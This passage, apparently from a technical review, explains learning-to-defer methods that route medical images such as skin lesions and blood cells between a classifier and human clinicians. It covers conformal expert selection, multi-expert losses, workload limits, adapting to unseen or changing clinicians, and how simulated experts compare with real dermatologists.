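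In the simple version, the system ranks the experts on each held-out image by their estimated chance of being right. It adds up those estimates from the top until it has included every expert who was right, and records the total. It then finds the value that 90% of the totals fall below. For a new image, it selects experts from the top of the ranking until the sum of their estimates reaches that value.

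Luck spoils this version. If a poor expert near the bottom of the ranking happens to be right, the total has to run through nearly the whole list, and the groups become far too large. The refined version includes expert j only if

s_j + β · (s_j − κ) > 1 − λ

The term with β lowers an expert's score if their estimated accuracy is below κ and raises it if their estimated accuracy is above κ. The system uses held-out cases to set λ so that, on average, it leaves out no more than 10% of the experts who would have been right.

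Verma and colleagues tested the conformal groups on CIFAR-10 with ten experts, each perfect on some classes. When only one or two experts knew the class, a fixed group of the top five scored below 80%, because the others could outvote them. The conformal groups scored about 90%. With three or more knowledgeable experts, the two approaches did equally well.

They did not try this on skin lesions. Their argument for groups assumes that extra consultations cost almost nothing, which isn't true of dermatologists. The 90% guarantee is an average over all images, so if melanomas are rare, the groups could omit the best expert on most of them and still meet it.

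### Choosing a clinician without training a deferral model

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* uses conformal prediction to list the possible diagnoses. The classifier answers if the list has only one diagnosis, and if it has several, the case goes to the expert who is best at telling them apart. The method works with any existing classifier and doesn't require training a deferral model.

The classifier gave the lesion in the earlier example probabilities of 0.60 for a mole, 0.30 for melanoma and 0.10 for a benign keratosis. Suppose the clinic accepts a 10% chance that the list will omit the true diagnosis. The system checks 1,000 labelled images and finds that the classifier gave the true diagnosis a probability of at least 0.25 in 90% of them. It therefore lists every diagnosis with a probability of 0.25 or more, which here means mole and melanoma.

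Each dermatologist has already diagnosed 140 test images, 20 of each diagnosis. The system looks only at the 20 moles and 20 melanomas, and only at answers of "mole" or "melanoma". The share of those answers that are right is the expert's "segregativity". Suppose two dermatologists have these records:

| | Right | Confused mole and melanoma | Gave another diagnosis | Segregativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
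| Dermatologist A | 27 of 40 | 9 | 4 | 27/36 = 75% |
| Dermatologist B | 24 of 40 | 3 | 13 | 24/27 = 89% |

The lesion goes to B, who rarely confuses the two. But this may be the wrong choice, because the measure ignores the 13 times that B gave some other diagnosis. B was right on 60% of these moles and melanomas, and A on 68%. If B can give any diagnosis, as in ordinary deferral, A is the better choice. Showing B the list and requiring a choice from it could solve the problem, but B would then be getting advice from the classifier.

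The HAM10000 test used nine simulated experts created with Verma and colleagues' procedure. The best of them was right on about 81% of images. In this table, "learned deferral" means Verma and colleagues' method applied to a classifier that had already been trained in the ordinary way.

| Network | Classifier alone | Learned deferral | Conformal routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.2% | 89.2%, deferring 15% | 89.6%, deferring 39% |
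| VGG-11-BN | 81.7% | 90.2%, deferring 12% | 90.0%, deferring 37% |
| DenseNet-161 | 83.9% | 90.2%, deferring 7% | 90.8%, deferring 32% |

Conformal routing was slightly more accurate with ResNet-18 and DenseNet-161, while learned deferral was slightly more accurate with VGG-11-BN. The largest gap, with DenseNet-161, was about 0.6 percentage points, and was the only one to exceed both methods' standard deviations over five runs. Conformal routing also referred far more lesions. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* attributes this to the learned method's better classifier, which became 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate after another 50 passes through the data. A clinic could give the conformal method a better classifier too, but the test doesn't show how much that would reduce referrals.

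Conformal routing needs 840 answers from each expert, 140 for the test images and 700 for choosing the accepted chance of omission and the way of scoring diagnoses. Learned deferral needs 8,000, so conformal routing cuts a dermatologist's labelling time from about 67 hours to 7. Over nine experts, it saves about 64,000 answers. But it also refers about 25 more lesions in every 100, so the extra referrals would cancel the saving after roughly 260,000 lesions. A national service could see that many quickly, though a single clinic might never do so. A clinic with changing staff gains more, because a new dermatologist only has to provide a set of test answers and nobody has to retrain the system.

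The simulated experts suit this method unusually well because it assumes that a dermatologist is equally good on all lesions with the same diagnosis, and most of the simulated experts work that way. A learned system could in principle discover that a dermatologist struggles with one kind of melanoma, but these experts have almost no weaknesses of that sort.

### Why more clinicians can make the classifier worse

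A larger pool can damage the classifier itself, as Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found. The cause lies in how the softmax loss divides up its outputs. At the minimum, the output for diagnosis k is

p_k = η_k / (1 + s_1 + … + s_J)

where η_k is the probability of that diagnosis. In the earlier example with one dermatologist, the outputs were 0.35 for a mole and 0.17 for melanoma. With ten dermatologists who are each right with probability 0.72, the denominator is 8.2 and the outputs fall to 0.07 and 0.04. "Mole" still has the higher output, so in theory nothing has gone wrong. But the network has to learn a much smaller difference from the same number of images, and it starts to confuse the diagnoses.

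Liu and colleagues added simulated experts on dog breeds to a test on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Increasing the number of experts from 4 to 20 raised the whole system's error from 42.7% to 48.0% with the softmax loss, and from 45.8% to 66.6% with the one-vs-all loss. A shared denominator can't explain the one-vs-all result, because one-vs-all outputs don't have one. The error probably rises because the same network is trained on questions about the experts and about the image's class, and the questions about experts come to outnumber the others.

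Of the experts who were right about a training image, their remedy counts only the one to whom the network already gives the highest score. The denominator then can't exceed 2, however many experts there are. With 20 dog experts, this reduced the error to 41.3% for softmax and 42.3% for one-vs-all.

Liu and colleagues also tested the remedy on medical images, though not on HAM10000. The Chaoyang set contains patches of colon tissue labelled by real pathologists. Two of them, with accuracies of 87% and 91%, served as experts, and the team simulated further experts with the same accuracies. Going from two experts to eight raised the error from 1.3% to 3.4% with the softmax system and from 1.2% to 2.0% with the remedy. On MiceBone, a set of microscope images of collagen fibres with eight real annotators, the error rose from 15.2% to 16.7% without the remedy and fell from 15.2% to 13.4% with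 it. The problem therefore occurs with real people's answers, but in these tests it raised the error by a percentage point or two.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that counting only one expert creates a new problem. If two experts are right about an image, training raises the score of the one already ahead and lowers the other's. A chance early lead can then become permanent, and a specialist in something rare may never receive a case. In one artificial test, Liu and colleagues' method never chose the specialist on images that the specialist and others all got right.

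Montreuil and colleagues instead separate the two estimates. One part of the network gives the diagnoses probabilities p_k that add up to 1. Another gives each expert an independent probability u_j of being right. With t_j equal to 1 if expert j was right and 0 otherwise, the loss is

L = −log p_y − (λ / J) · Σ_j [ t_j · log u_j + (1 − t_j) · log(1 − u_j) ]

The first term is the ordinary classifier loss and doesn't use the experts' answers. The second trains the estimate for each expert only on that expert's record, and dividing by J keeps a large pool of experts from dominating the loss. The system compares the highest p_k with the highest u_j, as in the optimal rule.

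This system had mixed results on three non-medical datasets. On CIFAR-10, with 32 simulated experts who largely duplicated one another, it classified 91.9% of images correctly, against 90.8% for a classifier alone, and was the only method tested that beat the lone classifier. It also did best with real people's labels for the same photographs. On Covertype, a set of records about forest land, the system scored 93.4% while its own classifier scored 94.1%, so deferring slightly lowered its accuracy.

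The HAM10000 results above fit the idea that joint training weakens the classifier. Learned deferral was 4 to 6 points more accurate when it started from a classifier that had already been trained in the ordinary way than when it trained everything together from the start. But the classifier trained first also had more training in total, which could explain some or all of the gain.

### Limits on each clinician's caseload

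The optimal rule does not account for clinicians' workloads, so if one dermatologist is slightly better than the rest on every lesion, that person receives every referral.

A limit on a clinician's time changes who should get which case. Suppose dermatologist A is right with probability 0.85 on either of two lesions but has time for only one. Dermatologist B is right with probability 0.80 on the first and 0.60 on the second. A should take the second, which gives 1.65 correct answers on average instead of 1.45. A system can reach the same result by subtracting a penalty from A's estimated accuracy and raising the penalty until A has time for every case referred to A. With a penalty of 0.10, A's adjusted accuracy is 0.75, so B gets the first lesion and A gets the second.

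*Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, which Nguyen, Do and Carneiro presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, builds workload constraints into training. According to *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, the method can also handle experts who have labelled only some of the images. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating what is missing and updating the model. DeCCaF, another method on the same list, accounts for experts' capacity and lets some errors count more than others, so it could in principle treat a missed melanoma as worse than a false alarm.

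Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the same three researchers, take a second approach in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*. They set a minimum share of images, ε, that the classifier must decide alone. If the average probability of choosing the classifier falls below ε during training, the square of the shortfall is added to the loss, with a weight that grows as training continues. This limits the clinicians' total work but not any one person's share. With ε at 0.6, the remaining 40% of images could all go to the same dermatologist.

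Zhang and colleagues have good reason to set the limit during training. The usual accuracy-deferral curve requires sorting all the test images first, and a clinic can't sort patients it hasn't seen yet. Training for different limits also produces different curves, so a researcher could pick the most favorable one. A clinic could still set a threshold using past cases, but another system might work better at that threshold.

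They report higher accuracy than earlier methods at equal workloads on all six of their data sets. For HAM10000 they used two simulated experts. Three of the other sets have real annotators, including a chest X-ray set whose three readers were right about 80%, 89% and 94% of the time. Some of the gain may come from their system's ability to combine a clinician's answer with the classifier's, which ordinary deferral can't do.

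### Deferring single pixels

DeferredSeg, Tian and colleagues' pixel-by-pixel method, adds routing scores to an existing outlining network, one for the network itself and one for each expert. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training raises an expert's probability where that expert labelled the pixel correctly and lowers it where the expert was wrong. It also raises the network's probability where the network was right. A separate loss term trains the outline itself, so adding experts doesn't flatten the network's predictions in the way Liu and colleagues describe.

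When the network and the experts are all right about a pixel, these routing terms favour them equally, so they don't discourage unnecessary deferral to clinicians. Tian and colleagues add a penalty for overloading some experts and neglecting others. This spreads the work but doesn't necessarily reduce it, and an even split may not suit a department where one radiologist has much less time. The share of deferred pixels is also a poor measure of effort, since a radiologist may need to study the whole scan to correct a small part of a tumour's edge.

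Tian and colleagues tested DeferredSeg with two base networks, MedSAM and CENet, using clinicians' annotations in some tests and artificial ones in others. Their summary refers to several medical benchmarks without naming the liver, and to clinicians without giving their speciality, so it is not evidence that DeferredSeg works on liver scans or with radiologists' annotations of them. A convincing liver test would need several radiologists to outline the same tumours independently, and a separate reference outline to judge them against.

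## Can a system defer to a clinician it was not trained with?

A system can adapt to a new clinician from a small sample of that person's past answers, at least in tests with simulated experts. The methods below use the sample to estimate how good the clinician is at each diagnosis, and select which cases to hand over based on that estimate. But the strongest results come from simulated experts who are perfect on one class and poor on the others. For ordinary clinicians, the idealised rule behind one of these methods would never defer a case, so the clinic has to choose how many cases to hand over.

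The deferral systems in the two previous sections learn about one dermatologist or a known pool of them. But different clinicians are on duty each day, trainees improve, and a hospital that buys a finished system has clinicians who took no part in its training. These are all forms of expert shift.

In the earlier example, the system should classify the lesion itself once a weaker locum replaces the dermatologist. If it was trained on the dermatologist's answers, it would still refer the lesion to the locum, because its deferral score is based on the dermatologist's performance. This would cause ten extra errors per hundred such lesions. Retraining would fix the problem, but it would require thousands of answers from the locum and thousands more from each later replacement.

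### Summarising a clinician in a few numbers

L2D-Pop, which Tailor and colleagues published in 2024, avoids retraining by giving the system a context set, which is a small collection of images with their true diagnoses and the answers of the clinician on duty. A small network converts each example into a list of numbers, and the system averages the lists to get a summary of the clinician. The summary has the same length whether the context set holds ten examples or a hundred, and the order of the examples doesn't affect it.

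The deferral score then depends on both the image x and the context set D. With the softmax loss from the single-expert case, training minimises

L = −log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_defer(x, D)

The formula is almost the same as before, but m now comes from a different expert at each training step. The system draws the expert from a training population, computes the summary from some of their answers, and calculates the loss using their other answers. The network learns how a summary relates to an expert's chance of being right, and can apply this to a new expert. Researchers call this meta-learning because the network learns how to adapt to different experts.

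Tailor and colleagues also developed a version with attention, which gives more weight to the context examples most similar to the new image. For example, a dermatologist might be right on 14 of 15 large melanomas in the context set but only 5 of 15 small ones. When the new lesion is small, attention can give the small melanomas more weight, whereas a plain average mixes the two groups. A third version takes a few extra training steps on the context set. Tailor and colleagues tested the approach on everyday photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions.

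But a new clinician may differ from everyone in the training population. Strong and colleagues argue in *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* that methods of this kind can then fail because they represent a clinician's skill as a list of numbers, with a fixed position for each class. Suppose every expert in training was especially good at moles, vascular lesions or benign keratoses. The network learns to refer a lesion when, say, the number in the "mole" position is high and the lesion looks like a mole. A new dermatologist who is especially good at melanoma has a high number in the "melanoma" position. That number was never high in training, so the network has not learned how to respond to it, although the right response is the same as for moles.

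### Estimating skill from fifteen answers

*Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (Strong and colleagues, February 2025, revised that May) replaces the learned summary with an ordinary statistical estimate of the expert's accuracy on each class. The estimate is a simple count with a margin of uncertainty, so a clinician can check it by hand.

Suppose a dermatologist has diagnosed 15 melanomas and was right on 12. Before counting any answers, assume that every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Statisticians write this starting assumption as Beta(1, 1). Each right answer adds one to the first number and each wrong answer adds one to the second, so the result is Beta(13, 4). For Beta(a, b), the mean and standard deviation are

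mean = a / (a + b) = 13 / 17 = 0.76

standard deviation = √( ab / ((a + b)² · (a + b + 1)) ) = √( 52 / 5,202 ) = 0.10

The mean is slightly lower than the raw score of 12/15 (0.80) because the starting assumption pulls it towards one half. The dermatologist's true accuracy on melanoma is still very uncertain, with a 95% probability of being between 0.54 and 0.93.

Asking a clinician to diagnose 15 images from each of the seven diagnoses in HAM10000 takes 105 images, or just under an hour at 30 seconds an image. The images have to be chosen by diagnosis, because a random sample of 105 would include only about one dermatofibroma on average.

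An hour's work may be enough for many decisions. Take the lesion from the earlier example again, and suppose that each of the dermatologist's three accuracies is uncertain by 0.10. If the errors in the three estimates are independent, the standard deviation of the dermatologist's overall chance of being right is

0.10 × √(0.30² + 0.60² + 0.10²) = 0.07

The dermatologist's advantage over the classifier was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12, so the estimate would wrongly rank the classifier higher only about 4% of the time. If the advantage were 0.02, the estimate would be wrong almost 40% of the time, but each mistake would lose only that 0.02.

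A clinic can also start from what it already knows about its staff. If its dermatologists have usually been right on about 80% of melanomas, it might use a Beta(8, 2) prior, which carries about as much weight as ten past answers. If a new arrival then gets 2 of 5 melanomas right, the estimated accuracy is 0.67 with this prior and 0.43 with Beta(1, 1). The 0.67 estimate is probably closer to the truth for an experienced dermatologist who had an unlucky run. But if the new arrival is a trainee who is weak on melanoma, the system would send them too many lesions until more answers came in.

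Small samples cause more trouble when the system looks for the expert's best class. A dermatologist who is right 80% of the time on every diagnosis has no speciality. But with 15 answers on each of seven diagnoses, there is a 72% chance that the dermatologist will get 14 or 15 right on at least one of them. The system will then estimate the dermatologist's accuracy on that diagnosis at 0.88 or higher and treat it as a strong point, although the difference is due to luck.

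The estimate is also the same for every image of a class. The dermatologist who was right on 14 of 15 large melanomas and 5 of 15 small ones has an estimated accuracy of 0.63 on melanoma, whatever the size of the new lesion. L2D-Pop with attention could in principle distinguish the two groups, but dividing a small context set more finely leaves fewer answers in each group to estimate from.

### A rejector that works without class names

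The rejector in the 2025 method takes six numbers as input. Each is tied to a role, such as "the class that the classifier ranks first" or "the class on which the expert is most accurate", rather than to a particular diagnosis. Four of them are below, with values for the lesion and the dermatologist in the earlier example.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Classifier's probability for its top class | 0.60 |
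| Expert's estimated accuracy on that class | 0.70 |
| Classifier's probability for the expert's best class | 0.30 |
| Expert's estimated accuracy on the expert's best class | 0.80 |

The top class here is "mole" and the dermatologist's best class is "melanoma", but the rejector receives only the numbers. If we swap the two names in the classifier's outputs, the true labels and the dermatologist's record, the classifier gives "melanoma" a probability of 0.60, and the dermatologist is most accurate on "mole", at 0.80. All four values stay the same because they depend on which class is the top class and which is the best class, not on what those classes are called. The other inputs also describe roles, so they don't change either. Since the rejector's inputs are identical, its decision about whether to refer the lesion is the same. This property is called permutation invariance. A system with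 one fixed position per diagnosis doesn't guarantee it, because swapping the names moves the numbers to different positions.

This lets the rejector apply what it learned from one kind of specialist to another. After learning when to defer to experts who are good at moles, it will defer in the same way to an expert who is equally good at melanomas, even if no such expert appeared in training.

The symmetry makes sense if every error counts the same, but in a clinic, missing a melanoma is worse than missing a dermatofibroma. If the classifier gives one lesion a 0.30 chance of being a melanoma and another a 0.30 chance of being a dermatofibroma, and all the role numbers match, the rejector must make the same deferral decision for both. A clinic that wants to refer the first more readily needs a rule outside the rejector, such as sending every lesion with more than a 5% chance of melanoma to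 a dermatologist.

Strong and colleagues published the revised method at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026 as *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*. That version also estimates an expert's skill from a context set and uses role-based inputs, and the paper includes a formal proof of permutation invariance. The only expert answers its training objective uses are those in the context sets, whereas L2D-Pop also needs each expert's answers on the images used to calculate the loss. If ten dermatologists each labelled the roughly 6,000 HAM10000 images in a 60% training split, they would give about 60,000 answers, compared with 1,050 for ten context sets of 105 images.

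The estimated skills can stand in for the missing answers. One simple way is to replace the term 1{m = y} in the loss, which records whether the expert was right about an image, with the expert's estimated accuracy on the image's true diagnosis. Write η_k for the probability that the diagnosis is k and s_k for the expert's accuracy on k. Averaged over the possible diagnoses, the replacement equals

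Σ η_k · s_k

Mozannar and Sontag derive a similar sum as the ideal weight on deferral, but in theirs the expert's accuracy can vary between images with the same diagnosis. Using a single accuracy for each diagnosis is therefore harmless when the expert is equally good on all images with that diagnosis, as most simulated experts are, but it hides the weakness of a dermatologist who struggles with small melanomas.

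### Experts who are perfect on one class

In the tests of the 2025 version, each simulated expert is always right on one class. On any other class, the expert gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise guesses. When p is low, experts with different specialities differ greatly in skill. When p is close to 1, they are all nearly perfect, so the choice of expert hardly matters.

A guess can also be right by chance, so if the expert guesses uniformly at random among K classes, their accuracy outside their speciality is p + (1 − p) / K.

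| Task | Classes | Accuracy outside speciality, p = 0.2 | Accuracy outside speciality, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 7 | 31% | 83% |
| Blood cells | 8 | 30% | 83% |
| "Liver Tumours" (apparently organ slices) | 11 | 27% | 82% |

At p = 0.2, such an expert resembles someone who has learned to recognise basophils and almost nothing else. A haematologist might be weaker on some cell types than others, but would not misname 70% of the cells outside their speciality.

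"Familiar" experts have specialities that appeared in training, and "unfamiliar" experts have specialities that did not. This tests the weakness described above, since a method that ties skill to fixed positions has no training examples of an expert who is good at the new class. The test is narrow, though, because the new experts follow the same formula as the old ones, with perfect accuracy on one class and equal accuracy across the others. A real newcomer could differ in other ways, such as being more reluctant to call a lesion malignant or being good at two diagnoses that are easy to confuse.

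In the summary of their paper's first version, Strong and colleagues report that, with highly diverse experts, their method beat the next best one by 1% to 16% when the experts were familiar and by 4% to 28% when they were unfamiliar. These ranges cover six image sets, including HAM10000, the blood cells and the organ slices. The larger gains with unfamiliar experts are consistent with the class-free inputs helping the rejector deal with new specialities.

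For blood cells at p = 0.2 with unfamiliar experts, the system's accuracy was 0.83, against 0.65 for the comparison method. The gain is 18 percentage points, or 28% of 0.65. Since 28% is also the top of the summary's range for unfamiliar experts, the summary's percentages appear to be relative gains, which look bigger than the differences in accuracy.

Both figures are much lower than the 96% that an ordinary network can reach by itself on these cells, because they are averaged over all deferral rates, including those at which a weak expert classifies most of the cells.

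Even allowing for that, 0.83 is surprisingly high. Suppose the classifier were perfect and the expert's speciality made up an eighth of the cells. The system could hand over the whole speciality without losing accuracy. Every further handover would lose 0.7 of a right answer on average, because the expert is right on only 30% of the remaining cells. System accuracy would fall in a straight line to 0.39 at a deferral rate of 1, and the average over the full range would be

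0.125 × 1 + 0.875 × (1 + 0.39) / 2 = 0.73

If the expert specialised in neutrophils, the largest class, the average would be 0.77, so a single expert of this kind could not reach 0.83 over the full range of deferral rates. The test must have differed from this simple description, perhaps by using a narrower range of rates or by choosing among several experts. The comparison between the two methods can still be fair if both were tested under the same conditions, but 0.83 is not the accuracy to expect from deferring to one such expert.

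On HAM10000, the result also depends on which specialities are unfamiliar. At p = 0.2, an expert who is perfect on moles is right on 77% of all images, because two thirds of them show moles, while an expert who is perfect on dermatofibromas is right on only 32%. If the mole specialist is in the familiar group, every method will score higher with familiar experts when it defers often, even a method that adapts perfectly to unfamiliar ones. A lower score with unfamiliar experts therefore measures failure to adapt only if the two groups are about equally accurate overall. Comparing two methods on the same group avoids this problem.

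The 2026 version adds a test on ImageNet-16H, a set of distorted photographs of everyday objects that human annotators sorted into 16 categories. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* reports consistent improvements with unseen experts on this set and on medical image benchmarks, including when the new experts differed from the training population. Human answers are a better test than answers generated by a formula, because people find some photographs of a class harder than others. But naming a distorted picture of a dog is a different skill from diagnosing a lesion, so the test does not show that the method can adapt to a new dermatologist.

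### The score that never favours an ordinary clinician

Strong and colleagues also state what the 2025 rule becomes in an idealised limit. Write p_max for the classifier's highest class probability, p_b for its probability for the expert's best class, and s_b for the expert's accuracy on that class. The system then defers only if

p_max ≤ p_b · s_b

An expert who is less than perfect on their best class can never satisfy this condition. No class has a higher probability than the top one, so p_b ≤ p_max. If s_b is below 1, then p_b · s_b ≤ p_max · s_b < p_max. The condition therefore requires both s_b = 1 and p_b = p_max, so the expert's best class must be the classifier's top class or tie with it.

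This rule would never send a lesion to a dermatologist who is right on 99% of melanomas and 95% of everything else, even if the classifier were completely uncertain about the diagnosis. The simulated experts can satisfy the rule because each is perfect on one class. But their estimated accuracy can't reach 1 with a Beta(1, 1) prior and a finite context set. An expert with 15 right answers out of 15 has an estimated accuracy of 16/17, or 0.94, and one with 100 out of 100 has 0.99. If the rule used these estimates directly, it would never defer to the simulated experts either.

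The limiting rule leaves out most of what the expert knows because it counts the product of probability and accuracy only for the expert's best class. The optimal rule adds up these products for all the diagnoses. For the earlier lesion, the expert's best class is melanoma and its product is 0.24. That is below the classifier's 0.60, so the system classifies the lesion itself. The sum over all diagnoses is 0.72, which is above 0.60, so the optimal rule refers the lesion to the expert.

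The accuracy-deferral curves don't show this, because they depend only on how the images are ranked for deferral. If the expert is imperfect, the difference p_b · s_b − p_max is negative for every image, but it is closer to zero for some than for others, so the images can still be ranked. A clinic could refer about 15% of its lesions by setting the threshold at the value that the top 15% of past lesions exceeded.

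The ranking can still be wrong. The three lesions below are examples for the same dermatologist, who is right on 80% of melanomas, 70% of moles and 60% of benign keratoses.

| | Lesion 1 | Lesion 2 | Lesion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of melanoma | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Probability of mole | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Probability of benign keratosis | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Score under the limiting rule | −0.36 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
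| Dermatologist's chance of being right | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| True gain from deferral | +0.12 | +0.24 | −0.11 |

If the dermatologist has time for two lesions, the limiting rule refers lesions 2 and 3. The expected number of right answers is then 0.60 + 0.74 + 0.79 = 2.13. Referring lesions 1 and 2 would give 0.72 + 0.74 + 0.90 = 2.36. A clinic might well want a dermatologist to see a lesion with a 90% chance of melanoma anyway because the disease is dangerous, but neither score takes that danger into account.

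The limiting rule ranks images much better for the simulated experts with low p. Suppose such an expert is perfect on one class and right with probability q on every other. The true gain from deferral is

q + (1 − q) · p_b − p_max

and the limiting score is p_b − p_max. If q is 0, the two are identical. Take one blood cell that the classifier assigns to the expert's speciality with probability 0.95, and another for which its top class has probability 0.50 and the expert's speciality has 0.10. The limiting score puts the first cell well ahead, at 0 against −0.40. At p = 0.2, where q is 0.30, that is the right order, because the true gains are 0.02 and −0.13. At p = 0.8, where q is about 0.83, the true gains are 0.04 and 0.34, so the second cell should go first. The settings with the most diverse experts are therefore also the ones in which ignoring the expert's other skills does least harm.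 Real dermatologists who are reasonably good at most diagnoses are more like the experts at p = 0.8.

A trained rejector may do better than its idealised limit. For the earlier lesion, the four inputs in the table give two terms of the sum, 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.66. This already exceeds the classifier's 0.60, so a network with these inputs could learn to refer the lesion. Referral would be harder to learn when more of the probability lies in other classes. Suppose the top class has a probability of 0.50 and the expert is right on 60% of its cases, while the expert's best class has a probability of 0.10 and an accuracy of 80%. The two terms add up to 0.38, which is below the classifier's 0.50. But if the expert is right on 75% of cases in the remaining classes, which have a total probability of 0.40, the full sum is 0.68 and favours the expert.

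Identity-Free Deferral still describes the rejector's input as a small set of role-based numbers. Any method of that kind can miss part of the expert's skill if none of the numbers reflects the remaining classes. A simple remedy would be to give the rejector the full sum as an extra input. The rejector would remain permutation invariant, because the sum doesn't depend on what the classes are called either. Swapping "mole" and "melanoma" only changes the order of its terms.

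If its classifier's probabilities are well calibrated, a clinic could put the new dermatologist's estimated accuracies into the optimal deferral rule without training a rejector. The rule would use only the mean of each skill estimate, because nothing else about the estimate affects the expected number of errors. This would be a useful baseline for any method that adapts to new experts, because comparing the two would show how much the trained rejector contributes.

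A fixed budget also creates a safety problem with weak clinicians. Under the optimal rule, a trainee who is less accurate than the classifier on every lesion receives no cases. But if the clinic refers 15% of lesions to whoever is on duty, the trainee still gets 15%, even if the context set clearly shows that the trainee is worse than the classifier, because the threshold depends only on the ranking. The clinic would need to compare the trainee's expected accuracy on the referred lesions with the classifier's, and send the lesions to someone else if the trainee's was lower.

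### When the same clinician changes

A context set describes the clinician at the time they gave the answers in it, but their reliability may change later. In the optimal deferral rule, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* replaces the expert's fixed chance of being right with α_t(x), the chance of being right about image x at time t. The classifier can stay the same, but the rejector must depend on time as well as on the image.

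Old answers can hide a clinician's recent improvement. Suppose a trainee was right on 60 of 100 melanomas last year and on 17 of 20 this month. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, all 120 answers give an estimated accuracy of 0.64, while this month's answers alone give 0.82. If the classifier is 70% sure that a lesion is a melanoma and the trainee is about equally good on the other possible diagnoses, the system keeps the lesion under the first estimate and refers it to the trainee under the second. But the recent estimate is less certain, with a standard deviation of 0.08 instead of 0.04, so a clinic that uses only the last few answers may mistake luck for improvement.

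The system could also keep learning as cases arrive. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Montreuil, Dang and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for a stream of cases and a pool of experts that changes over time. It works with bandit feedback, meaning the system receives feedback only on the option it chose. If it refers a lesion to one dermatologist, it doesn't learn what another would have said.

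The algorithm has a proven limit on its regret, the extra loss it accumulates compared with the best rule it could have followed. Over T cases, regret grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), or to √T under a condition that limits how noisy the data are. The guaranteed average regret per case therefore shrinks slowly as cases accumulate. Halving it takes eight times as many cases under the general guarantee and four times as many under the stronger one. The limit also grows with the number of experts, so a department with many short-term staff would have a weaker guarantee.

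In a clinic, feedback may arrive months later or never. A pathologist can confirm a melanoma after surgery, but doctors don't normally remove a lesion that the classifier has called a harmless mole. If the classifier was wrong, the error may go unnoticed until the cancer has grown, and by then the dermatologist whose skill the system was estimating may have left. An online system may also have to send a newcomer some cases before it can estimate their skill. A context set of old cases with confirmed diagnoses avoids both problems, because the correct answers are already available and the newcomer's mistakes harm no one.

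## Do simulated experts behave like real dermatologists and radiologists?

Simulated experts behave only partly like real dermatologists and radiologists. Real clinicians correctly read many images on which a classifier has low confidence, so the basic idea behind the simulations is sound. But clinicians also do worse than usual on those images, and they seem to err in a different direction from the simulated dermatologist in the best-known HAM10000 test. There is also evidence that some clinicians decide differently when they know that a system has abstained.

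Most of the simulated experts described so far are right with a fixed probability for each diagnosis. All melanomas are therefore equally hard for the expert, who is no more likely to fail on the ones that the classifier gets wrong than on any others. The expert's chance of being right is also the same whether or not the system deferred the case. The neural network that Verma and Nalisnick used as an expert is more realistic in one respect, because it is more likely to misclassify some melanomas than others, but deferral doesn't affect its answers either.

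### How accurate are real dermatologists?

Julien Anriot, Luc Thomas and colleagues tested physicians and AI systems on cases drawn from a set of 1,117, which deliberately included rare and atypical tumours. The study appeared in JAMA Dermatology, and Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) gives the main results. Each case paired photographs of the lesion with the patient's history and risk factors, and the task was to choose among nine diagnostic categories. One of the AI systems was PanDerm, a large model for skin images, which the team tested with and without the clinical photographs and patient data.

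| Reader or system | Accuracy over nine categories |
|---|---|
| Dermatologists with more than 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermatoscope images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with clinical photographs and patient data | 66.3% |
| All 652 physicians, on average | 65.9% |
| Readers with less than a year's experience | 59.1% |
| An older neural network | 56.7% |

The beginners and the experts differ in accuracy by about 15 percentage points. In the pool of ten simulated dermatologists that Verma and colleagues used, accuracy ranged from 14% to 80%. A system can gain much more by choosing the right person from a pool like that than from a department where everyone is between 59% and 74%. Individual physicians surely vary more than these group averages do, but a dermatology department is very unlikely to include someone who guesses at random.

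The physicians also erred toward calling lesions malignant. On the simpler question of whether a lesion was malignant, the image-only PanDerm had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 and correctly cleared 94% of benign lesions. If balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, PanDerm's sensitivity was about 70%. The physicians had a higher sensitivity but a balanced accuracy of only 0.65, so they must have cleared fewer than 60% of the benign lesions. *What is AI?*, a review of AI in dermatology, describes a similar pattern in an earlier test on dermatoscope images, where dermatologists had a sensitivity of 74.1% and a specificity of 60%.

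Verma and Nalisnick's simulated expert, by contrast, appears to lean toward diagnosing moles. It correctly identified 95% of moles but 21% of melanomas, as one might expect of a network trained mostly on images of moles.

Clinicians also differ in how cautious they are, and this can matter more than how skilled they are. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* gives the results of one small study by profession:

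| Readers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 board-certified dermatologists | 64.7% | 65.4% | 65% |
| 10 dermatology residents | 70.4% | 59.0% | 65% |
| 8 physician assistants | 80.5% | 48.1% | 64% |

By the last column, the groups are almost equally good at telling benign lesions from malignant ones. But among 100 lesions of which 10 are malignant, a typical dermatologist in this study would be right on about 65 and miss three or four of the cancers, while a typical physician assistant would be right on about 51 and miss two. A system that counts all errors equally would therefore choose the dermatologist, despite the additional missed cancers. One can build a simulated expert with these accuracies, but the common methods, such as combining perfect skill on one diagnosis with random guesses on the rest, don't reproduce this trade-off between false alarms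 and missed cancers.

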